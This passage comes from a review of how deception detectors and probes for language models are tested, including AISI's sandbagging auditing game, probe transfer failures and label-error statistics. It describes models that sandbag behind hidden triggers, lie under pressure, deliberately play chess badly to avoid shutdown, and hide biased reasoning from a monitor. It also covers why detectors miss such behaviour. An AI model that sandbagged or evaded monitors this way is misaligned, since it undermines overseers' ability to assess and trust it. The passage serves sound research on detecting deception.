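Deception probes can mistake fiction for deception. Natarajan and colleagues found that their baseline probe flagged many innocent pieces of creative writing, and they cite earlier work with similar results. In one of those studies, Levy (2024) concluded that a related classifier mostly separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. The classifier had high sensitivity but low specificity. A test with no fiction among its honest examples would not have revealed this problem.

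Honest answers from a model with a reason to lie can be just as difficult to classify. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The baseline probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which would help to explain the AUROC of 0.374. A detector most needs to classify these honest answers correctly, because people will mainly use it when a model has a reason to lie.

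A developer who finds too many false alarms can raise the threshold, but this may greatly reduce sensitivity. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on transcripts of agents that use software tools under pressure. The probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. If honest turns under pressure score higher than neutral ones, the developer would need an even higher threshold to keep the same false alarm rate, and the probe might then catch very little.

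This problem is easier to fix than the shortage of subtle deception, because honest examples are plentiful. When only one output in 1,000 is deceptive, nearly everything in a random sample of real traffic is honest. The invented detector would flag 2.95% of such a sample, very close to its true false positive rate of 2.9%, so the share flagged would be a good estimate of that rate without any labelling.

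### Harmless models that looked guilty

The UK AI Security Institute tested how well investigators can clear innocent models in an exercise published in December 2025. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a contest between two teams. A "red team" trained five models, and a "blue team" had to work out which of them were sandbagging. These are the two that did:

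- Cedar imitated a much weaker model on many tasks, unless the prompt began with a secret string.
- Oak did the same on hacking challenges, but only when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation.

The other three were harmless. Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, a habit the red team also gave Oak. Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, so that it looked like a larger model performing badly.

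In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and was not allowed to train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It accused all three harmless models, each with over 90% confidence, and said that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

The blue team relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, so probes were not the main cause of this failure. Its probes, which followed Apollo's method, gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tasks. Later analysis confirmed that these scores were higher when Cedar was sandbagging than when the secret string unlocked its abilities, even after controlling for whether its answers were correct. The team would have made somewhat better predictions if it had trusted its probes more.

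The blue team had reasons to distrust its probes. Double negatives and repeated options set off the probes on Baobab and Oak. The rules barred the red team from training its models against probes, so it gave them habits that had caused false alarms before. The blue team could see this happening but had no clean way to correct for it. When it told Oak to sandbag, the final-layer probe's scores did not rise, which showed that the probe did not work at all on that model.

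Maple came under suspicion because of the honest examples the blue team used to decide what counted as a high score. These were a small set of harmless conversations that the model had not written, and Maple scored higher on its evaluation tasks than on this baseline. The difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used the larger and more varied Alpaca collection. Alpaca is a set of plain instructions, so even simple honest examples can be adequate for some purposes if there are enough different ones.

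Harmless models were easier to clear in a practice round, where they had no odd habits. In that round the blue team used only transcripts and prompts and accused none of the three harmless models, whereas it accused all three in the main game. The distracting habits don't explain the whole difference between the rounds, because the red team made only a token effort in practice and the sandbagging models were also easier to catch. With ten models and one blue team, the exercise is too small to estimate error rates.

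The red team chose Baobab's habits to cause false alarms, but most harmless models aren't designed by an opponent. A test made up of models like Baobab would understate a detector's specificity in ordinary use, which is spectrum bias in the opposite direction. The deceptive models may be unrepresentative too. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the exercise, points out that a model that sandbagged for its own reasons would probably have to think about when and how to do so, and might be easier to catch.

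### What clear examples are good for

Smith and colleagues argue that testing a deception detector requires "clear and unambiguous labelled examples". If a tenth of the labels in a balanced test were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would appear to have only 90% sensitivity and specificity. Researchers who began with borderline cases might therefore abandon a method that worked.

Clear examples are also enough to show that some methods don't work. The simplest probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* compares a model's activations for "yes" and "no" after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" On Llama-3.3-70B, it separated the assistant's facts from the characters' falsehoods with an AUROC of only 0.549, even in the version of the test where the system prompt revealed the label. A similar probe based on the question "Are you being deceptive?" scored 0.196.

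Researchers can still build difficult examples with reliable labels, but this means using a model that somebody trained to misbehave. The red team knew that Cedar was sandbagging because the secret string restored its performance, yet the blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

An example can also be clear without being the kind of deception that matters most. Smith and colleagues contrast an opossum that plays dead by instinct with a poker player who bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be more like the opossum. Detectors developed on such simple cases might still work on complex ones, since machine learning models have often generalised from simple training examples, but researchers need complex examples to find out.

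If a detector is tested only on clear-cut examples, a good result leaves its sensitivity in use very uncertain. Suppose it catches 95% of blatant deception, but only one in five real cases is blatant and the rest are subtle. Its overall sensitivity is 19% (0.2 × 95%) if it catches no subtle deception, and 95% if it catches subtle deception just as well as blatant deception.

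## Why do detectors fail on kinds of deception they were not trained on?

A detector that does well on one kind of deception often does much worse on another. It may have learned a shortcut. Even if the model represents every kind of deception in some common way, the detector may have relied on something else that worked on the training data, such as an instruction to lie. Alternatively, the model may represent different kinds of deception differently. A detector could then learn exactly what separates flattery from honest agreement and still miss sandbagging, much as a throat swab for streptococcus misses viral sore throats.

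A drop in accuracy on a new dataset fits both explanations. Suppose a probe reads two numbers from the activations. The first is +1 for every deceptive answer and −1 for every honest one, and the second is +1 for fiction and −1 for plain text. If all the deceptive training answers are fiction and all the honest ones are plain text, the probe gives both numbers the same weight. In a new dataset where the honest answers are fiction and the deceptive ones are plain text, the two numbers cancel, so every answer scores 0 and the AUROC is 0.5.

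Suppose instead that the first number responds only to flattery and the second only to sandbagging. A probe trained on flattery gives the second number no weight, because it never varied in training. Sandbagged and honest answers then get the same score, and the AUROC is again 0.5.

More varied examples of the same deception would fix the first probe, but the second needs examples of sandbagging. Leave-one-dataset-out testing, which Fomin used on malicious prompts, measures how much performance drops on the held-out dataset but doesn't show which kind of examples a probe needs.

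### Training on a model's own lies

A simpler cause might be that many detectors learn from off-policy text, which the model did not generate itself and which may lack the features that distinguish a model's own lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* by getting open-weight models to lie in 12 settings. They usually asked a question neutrally to find out what the model took to be true, then asked again under pressure. In one setting, a chess-playing model learns that it will be shut down if its rating goes above a limit. In another, earlier examples teach the model that a star marks the correct option. The model then picks a starred wrong option and justifies the choice without mentioning the star.

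In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" about their own transcripts, using half the kinds of lie for training and the other half for testing. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking a model without this training.

Off-policy data therefore can't be the only reason that detectors fail to transfer. It might still make the problem worse, but testing that would require comparing the same lies in on-policy and off-policy form. The experiment also used fine-tuned language models as detectors, so it doesn't show how well a probe trained on the same lies would do.

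How well detectors transferred to new kinds of deception depended on how similar the settings looked. Training on "ASCII capability denial", in which a model denies an ability it has, helped detectors catch deliberately bad chess. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play, even though both sets came from the MASK benchmark. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data did not improve transfer, and most of the gain on the kinds of lie it covered came from the first 400 examples.

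Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned surface features, such as the way a model denies an ability. They report that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lies. But two settings that look alike may also involve the same kind of deception. Denying an ability and playing chess badly are both forms of sandbagging, so a model might well represent them similarly.

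Some of the examples may not have been lies. The researchers had a judge model review their labels, and about a quarter of the labels changed. They suggest that the model in the star setting may not have access to the real reason for its choice, in which case it is making up an explanation rather than hiding the real one. A model playing a press officer may likewise hold different beliefs while in the role. These examples would then share no signal of lying with the others.

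A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, detected lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 using simple prompts and no fine-tuning. A capable monitor can therefore recognise many kinds of lie from a transcript. Some of the transcripts were easy to classify, though, because the system prompt contained an instruction to lie.

### Rankings that reverse

Probes can do worse than chance on a new kind of deception. In August 2026 an independent researcher trained probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three of Apollo's datasets: role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. On held-out examples from the training dataset, each model's mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across the 30 tests on a dataset the probe was not trained on, the mean was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273.

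The AUROCs are below 0.5 in all five models, which suggests that the probes use some feature that goes with deception in one dataset and with honesty in the other. If the models represented role-play lies and sandbagging in unrelated ways, we would expect AUROCs near 0.5. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but without labelled examples from a new dataset, nobody would know to reverse its scores.

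The topic of the questions could be such a feature. The sandbagging answers come from two sources, MMLU (general knowledge) and WMDP (knowledge useful for making weapons). In a follow-up with 912 of these answers, only 21 deceptive ones came from MMLU and 29 honest ones from WMDP. Ranking the answers by source alone gives an AUROC of 0.946. A probe that happened to score weapons questions lower than general ones would therefore rank the answers in almost exactly the wrong order. It is not known whether the probes use this clue, but it could also help explain why even the smallest model's probe reached at least 0.99 when trained and tested on sandbagging.

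Transfer also depends on which tokens the detector uses. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, averaging the activations over the whole answer, as the original test did, gave an AUROC of 0.221 for transfer from role-play to sandbagging. Training and testing on only the last four tokens gave 0.577. The reversal is therefore not a fixed property of how this model represents the two kinds of deception.

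These results don't refute Apollo's, which came from a model with 70 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B, not the small models, wrote all the answers, and a model with 1 billion parameters may not recognise its deliberately wrong answers as wrong. The role-play set also had only 84 honest answers. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* page reports that, on the original model, a probe trained on role-play worked well at telling honest from deceptive responses but did not tell deceptive responses from ordinary chat.

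### One probe or many?

Natarajan and colleagues argue that deception is several different things and that developers should use a separate probe for each. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and dishonest prompts, the facts that followed them, the layer, and the tokens the probe read. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

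These percentages depend on how widely the researchers vary each factor, and they wrote dozens of prompt pairs but tried only three layers on Gemma. Still, the prompts clearly matter a great deal. Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But the probes may have learned the wording of the prompts instead, which could produce the same result.

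They then wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffs, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets:

| Probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's original prompts | 0.689 | |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| The best of the 16 kinds for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The researchers chose the probes in the last row after seeing how each had done on the same dataset, so the 0.108 is an upper limit, not a gain that a developer could expect. Picking the best of many results also inflates it. If 16 probes were equally good and their measured AUROCs differed only through random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest-scoring one would, on average, appear about 0.05 better than it was.

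However, random error can't explain the whole gain. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance. This shows that some probes consistently work better on some datasets, though the reason could be a dataset's format or topic rather than the kind of deception it contains.

Natarajan and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which the probe matched to each dataset was fixed in advance. They generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception, with prompts worded differently from the training prompts. The matching probe was among the best three for eight of the 16, where chance would give three, and it beat the probe with Apollo's prompts for 12. This supports the idea that the kinds differ. But many probes did well on several of the new datasets, and the probes for six kinds, including evasion, forgery and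 white lies, gave very similar scores, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may partly detect a shared intention to deceive.

Probes trained directly on each evaluation dataset reached AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations nearly always contain something that separates the two classes. But each dataset was split at random into training and test examples, so the probes could have learned a shortcut peculiar to that dataset.

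### Deception without a false statement

Some detectors are trained on a definition that leaves out some kinds of deception. A truth probe learns to separate true statements from false ones, but people can deceive without saying anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the example of Bronston, a witness in a US court case who was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one, which was true but concealed that he had also had personal accounts.

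Berger wrote honest, false and misleading answers to 97 questions. For example, the misleading answer to a question about which industry Broadcom operates in is "Broadcom originally manufactured LEDs". Given two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer for 74 questions and Llama-3.1-8B for 67, so these two models can deceive in this way when told to, though Mistral 7B mostly could not.

Berger then fed all the answers to the models and scored them with truth probes. One version of each probe was trained and tested on bare statements, and the other on statements that followed a question. These are the shares that the probes flagged:

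| Model and version | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bare statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, with questions | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, bare statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, with questions | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral, bare statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, with questions | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The probes for bare statements missed about half the misleading truths, and the half they caught are hard to count as successes. A sentence about Broadcom's early products is not misleading without the question, so the probe was flagging a true statement for some other reason, perhaps because the fact is less familiar.

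When the question was included, the probes in all three models flagged more misleading truths and fewer honest answers. Berger suggests that these probes may detect what an answer is meant to communicate as well as whether it is true. They might also respond to answers that don't fit the question, and so flag a harmless change of subject. The Mistral probes are the least informative because they were only 61% to 66% accurate on ordinary true and false statements.

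Removing the shortcuts from a truth probe's training data would not solve this problem, because even a perfect truth probe would miss every statement that is true but misleading.

### Evidence for a shared signal

Other experiments suggest that different kinds of deception have something in common, but that probes trained on narrow data fail to learn it. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but fell sharply when the style of the text changed. When the probes were trained on examples in several styles, their mean AUROC on unseen styles was between 0.979 and 0.983. The activations must therefore have contained a usable signal, which the probes learned to use once their training data was more varied.

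But changing the style of a text does not change the kind of deception it contains. In the same study, transfer between datasets failed, and the choice of layer did not explain the failure. A single direction in the activations gave AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, whereas probes that used five or more directions recovered the signal. A probe could therefore weight these directions in a way that suits one dataset but not another.

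Yoo and Skapars tried to find out which directions transfer. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with Apollo's role-play data and broke the activations down into principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. They then searched for the components that gave the best results on insider trading and sandbagging. With only 8 to 15 of these components, a probe trained on role-play did nearly as well as one trained on the new dataset.

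This result contrasts sharply with the reversed rankings, which included the same model and pair of datasets. A probe trained on the role-play data can evidently detect sandbagging if it ignores most of the other features that distinguish the role-play examples, which fits the shortcut explanation well. However, the search used labels from the new dataset, so it has the same weakness as Natarajan and colleagues' choice of the best probe. With many components to choose from, some combination may fit the new labels for reasons unrelated to deception.

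Yoo and Skapars therefore also tried a method that needs no data from the new dataset. A language model looked at the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judged whether the component seemed to represent deception in general. The improvement can be expressed as the share of the gap that the method closes:

share of gap closed = (new AUROC − ordinary AUROC) / (best AUROC − ordinary AUROC)

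The judge's choices closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best possible one on insider trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. For example, if the ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.60 and the best possible one 0.95, the judge's choices would give AUROCs of about 0.87 and 0.69. The components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily seemed to represent surface features of the role-play data.

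Instructed and spontaneous deception also seem to overlap. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* compared them in Llama-3.1-70B. The spontaneous scenarios gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so. A probe trained on these scenarios had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, and it can't have learned to detect an instruction to deceive, because its training examples contained none. A probe trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception.

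The study also measured the cosine between the directions that represent the two settings, which would be 1 if they were identical. It was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. But a probe trained to distinguish fabrication from omission under instruction recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. The difference between deception and honesty transferred much better than the difference between kinds of deception. Scenarios in both settings had the same basic form, with a fact in the system prompt and a question about it, so this transfer was easier than one from role-play to multiple-choice questions.

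*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that general and specific signals coexist. The researchers trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of true and false statement, such as facts about the world, logical inferences and facts within fiction. Probes trained on one type worked on the others, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. A probe trained on every type together did well on all of them, including sycophancy. A general signal may therefore exist even when a probe fails to transfer.

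Ying and colleagues suggest, though, that a probe trained on every available kind of deception may just add up several specific signals. If so, it would still miss a kind of lie that was not in its training data, and they warn that new kinds may evade even broadly trained detectors.

They also found a measure that predicts transfer almost perfectly, explaining 98% of the variance in AUROC:

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

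Here w_A and w_B are the weights of probes trained on two datasets, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. So a probe does well on a new dataset when its scores are similar to those of a probe trained on that dataset. This is unsurprising, and it doesn't show whether either probe has learned a shortcut.

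Comparing models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is more informative. Probes trained on four of the types reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B, but 0.62 in the chat version. Post-training seems to have made the model's activations for sycophantic lies less similar to those for other falsehoods. A shortcut in the datasets would not easily explain this difference.

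### Tests that could separate the explanations

One way to test whether a detector relies on a suspected shortcut is to remove the shortcut from the training data while keeping the kind of deception the same. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* came close to doing this. An earlier type of probe, trained on simple true and false statements, had an AUROC of 0.105 when the true answer disobeyed an instruction about brackets. The researchers added training questions where the system prompt demands the false answer, so that obedient answers were no longer always true. The new probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the brackets test.

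That result mainly confirms that the added examples had their intended effect. The results for invented characters, such as the flat-earther, are more interesting because these characters appeared nowhere in the training data. When the true and false answers followed the same character's prompt, the AUROC rose from 0.885 to 0.976, so part of the original error probably came from a shortcut. However, the new probe also learned from a third topic, chemical symbols, which may have contributed to the improvement.

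Another test varies how the model came to lie. Cooney and colleagues found that detectors did much worse on model organisms, which had been trained to lie, than on models prompted to lie. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for Apollo's type of probe, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "Did you lie?" probe. The model organisms also lied about different things than the prompted models did, so training was not the only difference between them.

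To test whether the probes failed because of the kind of lie or because of the model organisms' training, the researchers prompted ordinary models to secretly assume the user's gender, as some of the model organisms do. Apollo's type of probe was still near chance, so it had trouble with this kind of lie even without the training. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted models, so its drop on the model organisms probably came from the training.

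Part of the fall in accuracy came from the threshold. Apollo's type of probe had an AUROC of 0.75 on model organisms, well above chance, but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52. The probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, but its threshold had been set on ordinary chat and was wrong for these models.

A fuller test would vary the kind of deception and the format independently. Researchers could collect role-play lies and sandbagging, each as free dialogue and as multiple-choice answers, with honest answers from the same prompts. A probe trained only on role-play lies in dialogue should then behave differently under each explanation:

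| Test examples | If the probe relies on cues specific to dialogue | If the model represents the two kinds differently |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play lies, multiple choice | AUROC falls | AUROC stays high |
| Sandbagging, dialogue | AUROC stays high | AUROC falls |

If both AUROCs fell, comparing the two drops would show which problem matters more. The researchers would also have to leave out any instruction to deceive, use only questions that the model can answer, and balance the topics, which are not balanced in the existing sandbagging set.

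## How does the method of labelling change the measured accuracy?

A detector's measured accuracy depends on the labels it is scored against, and labelling an answer a lie means making a claim about what the model believed when it wrote the answer. As with medical tests, wrong labels can make a detector look less accurate than it is, or more accurate if its errors match those in the labels.

### Why a label needs a claim about belief

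Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something. A false statement alone doesn't establish this, because the model may be mistaken. We can often infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour because we know roughly what it wants. But we are unsure about both the beliefs and the goals of a language model, and in an ordinary conversation its only actions are further statements.

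Some deceptive behaviour may be unplanned. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned this to hide its reasons, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. The summaries would look the same either way, so researchers would have to vary the circumstances, for instance by telling the model that there is no monitor, and see whether its behaviour changes.

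Role-play also makes it unclear whether a false statement is deceptive. In the insider-trading test that Apollo used, the prompt gives the model the elaborate persona of a trading bot called Alpha. When Alpha hides its insider tip from its boss, the model may be trying to deceive someone, or it may take the prompt as a request to play a deceptive character. In the second case, it would not be lying, just as an actor who says false things on stage is not lying to the audience.

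A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, which contradicts what it says in other conversations, so a simple comparison of its answers would label the claim a lie. But Gemini kept to the claim unless the researchers presented convincing contrary evidence or used prompts that were close to jailbreaks. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect, so the researchers doubt that it was merely following instructions. They think the original prompt changed its belief about itself, in which case the claim was honest.

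Asking a model the same question in several wordings may not reveal what it believes, because a model that is keeping up a lie will give consistent false answers. Researchers therefore ask in a separate, neutral conversation and assume that the belief carries over, but the Qwen example casts doubt on that assumption. Some models also describe themselves inaccurately. Cooney and colleagues found that, besides its false confessions of sandbagging, the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed to four other hidden behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

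### Labels that claim less

Researchers can set intentions aside and try to detect only knowing falsehoods. Liars' Bench does this, and so do Cooney and colleagues. The approach avoids having to establish what the model intended and makes examples easier to collect. Smith and colleagues think it may be promising but point out that it still requires a claim about what the model believes. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may know that its answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is also debatable whether a line of fiction is false. Even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would miss true but misleading statements like the ones Berger wrote.

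A model's behaviour can be better evidence of what it believes than its answer to another question. Cooney and colleagues gave their gender-assuming models new tasks where the user's gender mattered but nobody asked about it, such as translations into a language with gendered verb forms. The models built on Qwen 3.5 27B acted on the trained belief in 60% of these tasks, and those built on Qwen 3.6 27B in 78%. An earlier model organism, trained to believe that the user was female, assumed a male user 23% of the time. Even a model that fully held the belief would score below 100%, because many of the tasks have acceptable answers that don't depend on the user's gender.

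Most model organisms come with weaker evidence than this. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of them and found that the makers of three had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One of those three families includes Cedar and Oak, whose makers wrote that these models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If a lie detector fails on such a model, it may have missed a lie, or the model may not have been lying. Researchers can also try to plant a belief by training a model on invented documents that treat it as fact. They then have to check whether the model holds the belief, and Smith and colleagues note that this training sometimes fails to instil a belief, particularly an implausible one.

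A dataset could label a statement as a lie when it contradicts the belief that a probe reads from the model. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes for correct answers with the outputs of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two early language models. The probes and outputs sometimes disagreed, which other researchers had taken as evidence of lying, but in most of these cases the probe or the model was uncertain. Cases where the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right were common in only one of three datasets, where the probe also made many errors. Current models are far more capable, but a disagreement can still come from uncertainty. Labels based on a probe would also inflate the measured accuracy of any similar probe later tested on them.

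Whether labels need to capture what a model believes depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that detectors will help auditors find harmful behaviour, from a "strong hope", that they will justify confident claims about what a model believes. For the weak hope, it may be enough to label whether a model pursued its hidden goal.

### How much do the labels move?

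Hopkins and colleagues first labelled their examples by simple rules, such as whether a model changed its answer after the user expressed an opinion. They then gave GPT-5 the correct answers and other background data and had it review the labels. The review changed about 25% of the labels overall and 46% of those for "self-sycophancy", where a model favours text it takes to be its own.

Many of the original errors probably came from chance. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly and would change 10% of its answers if asked again. The researchers ask again and add a user's wrong opinion, which causes another 50 changes. The rule labels all 150 changes as sycophancy, although 100 of them would have happened without the user's opinion. A detector that flagged all of the other 50 and nothing else would appear to have a sensitivity of 33%.

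Hopkins and colleagues report that GPT-5's labels often matched their own better than the original labels did. However, they compared GPT-5 with only one person, on five or ten examples per category. It agreed with that person on all ten examples of sycophancy, but on only seven of ten unfaithful explanations and six of ten examples from games. Even the perfect score is weak evidence, since a judge that agreed 75% of the time would get ten out of ten about once in 18 attempts. They also instructed GPT-5 not to infer intent, so its labels describe false or misleading content, not strategic deception. They write that they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

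Disagreement on this scale also occurs outside AI. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, cites disagreements between expert labellers of up to 25% in medical research and about 30% in the interpretation of satellite images.

Cooney and colleagues found a similar problem in the part of Liars' Bench that tests knowledge useful for making weapons. There, a model counts as lying if it answers a question correctly under harmless wordings but wrongly when the user mentions a harmful purpose. A checking model that does not refuse harmful questions disputed the official answer for 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. A wrong official answer doesn't necessarily make the label wrong, because the tested model may also believe that answer and knowingly contradict it. But the higher rate among the lies suggests that many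 of them concern questions with doubtful answers, where a model might easily change its answer without meaning to deceive. The problem was much smaller in another set of answers collected with the same method. The checking model judged only one label in that set plainly wrong, and the researchers disagreed with that judgement, though 15 questions seemed ambiguous.

Labels based only on the chosen letter can also be misleading. On an earlier version of these prompts, Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then told the user that this was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the plan. Such labels would count these responses as lies despite the immediate admission.

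### What label errors do to sensitivity

The effect of label errors is easy to calculate if they are independent of the detector's errors. This means that, among deceptive outputs, the detector is no more likely to miss the ones that the reference standard misses, and likewise for false alarms among honest outputs. The detector's apparent sensitivity is then

apparent sensitivity = [Se × Se_r × π + (1 − Sp)(1 − Sp_r)(1 − π)] / [Se_r × π + (1 − Sp_r)(1 − π)]

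Here Se and Sp are the detector's true sensitivity and specificity, Se_r and Sp_r are the reference standard's, and π is the base rate. The numerator is the probability that the detector and the reference standard both label an output deceptive, and the denominator is the probability that the reference standard labels it deceptive. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the formula in the numerator for a pair of blood tests.

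A detector that catches 90% of deception can appear to catch only 62% when the labels it is tested against contain errors. Suppose the detector and the reference standard that supplies the labels both have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 2,000 of 20,000 outputs (10%) are deceptive. The reference standard correctly labels 1,800 of these as deceptive, but also mislabels 900 of the 18,000 honest outputs, so a third of its 2,700 positive labels are wrong. The detector flags 90% of the 1,800 and 5% of the 900, or 1,665 in total. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 1,665 out of 2,700, or 62%.

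The loss depends heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 87% |
| 10% | 62% | 94% |
| 1% | 18% | 95% |

In theory, sensitivity does not depend on the base rate, but Foody shows that measured sensitivity does when the reference standard is imperfect. A detector could therefore seem to get much worse when researchers move from a balanced test set to realistic traffic, even if its true error rates and the labeller's stay the same.

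Shared errors have the opposite effect. Suppose the detector and the reference standard still each miss 200 deceptive outputs and wrongly flag 900 honest ones, but nine-tenths of these errors are the same. The detector then misses only 20 of the 1,800 outputs correctly labelled deceptive and flags 810 of the 900 wrongly labelled deceptive. Its apparent sensitivity is 2,590 out of 2,700, or 96%, and its apparent specificity is 99.4%. If three-quarters of the errors were the same, the two effects would roughly cancel, and the apparent sensitivity would match the true value of 90% only by coincidence.

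Kohn and colleagues think shared errors are the more common case in medicine, because mild disease is hard for most tests to detect. The same may well be true of deception. A language-model judge and a language-model monitor could both miss a subtle omission, and a probe trained on a judge's labels could learn the judge's mistakes.

If researchers know how often the reference standard errs, they can try to undo the damage. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compared two methods and preferred this one:

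corrected sensitivity = (F × Sp_r − b) / (R − N × (1 − Sp_r))

F is the number of outputs the detector flags, b is the number of flagged outputs that the reference standard labels honest, R is the number of outputs that the reference standard labels deceptive, and N is the total number of outputs. With independent errors, the example gives (2,700 × 0.95 − 1,035) / (2,700 − 1,000), which is 90%, the true value. In a real case, the correction raised the estimated sensitivity of a cell test for precancerous changes from 65% to 89%. The reference standard was biopsy, which had a specificity of 91%, so some of the patients counted as cases probably did not have the changes.

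But the method assumes that errors are independent, and it performed badly in simulations where they weren't. If nine-tenths of the errors were shared, it would give the detector a sensitivity of 144%, which is obviously wrong. If one-fifth were shared, it would give 99%, which is also too high but looks believable. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also found that the method can produce impossible values at base rates below 10%, even when the errors are independent.

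### Correcting the base rate

Label errors also distort estimates of how common deception is, and developers need those estimates to predict what share of flags will be correct. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use antibody tests to find out how many people have had an infection. As Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie (2022), in *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*, explain, the share of people who test positive is usually a biased estimate. The standard correction, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, is

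estimated base rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The reference standard above labels 13.5% of outputs as deceptive. The correction gives (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10, which is the true base rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this formula to language models that grade other models' answers. They show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The reference standard above would overstate base rates below one third and understate those above it. They estimate the judge's error rates from a sample labelled by people, and calculate a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in that sample. In one case, for a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, they needed about 200 human labels to make the interval narrower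 than 10 percentage points.

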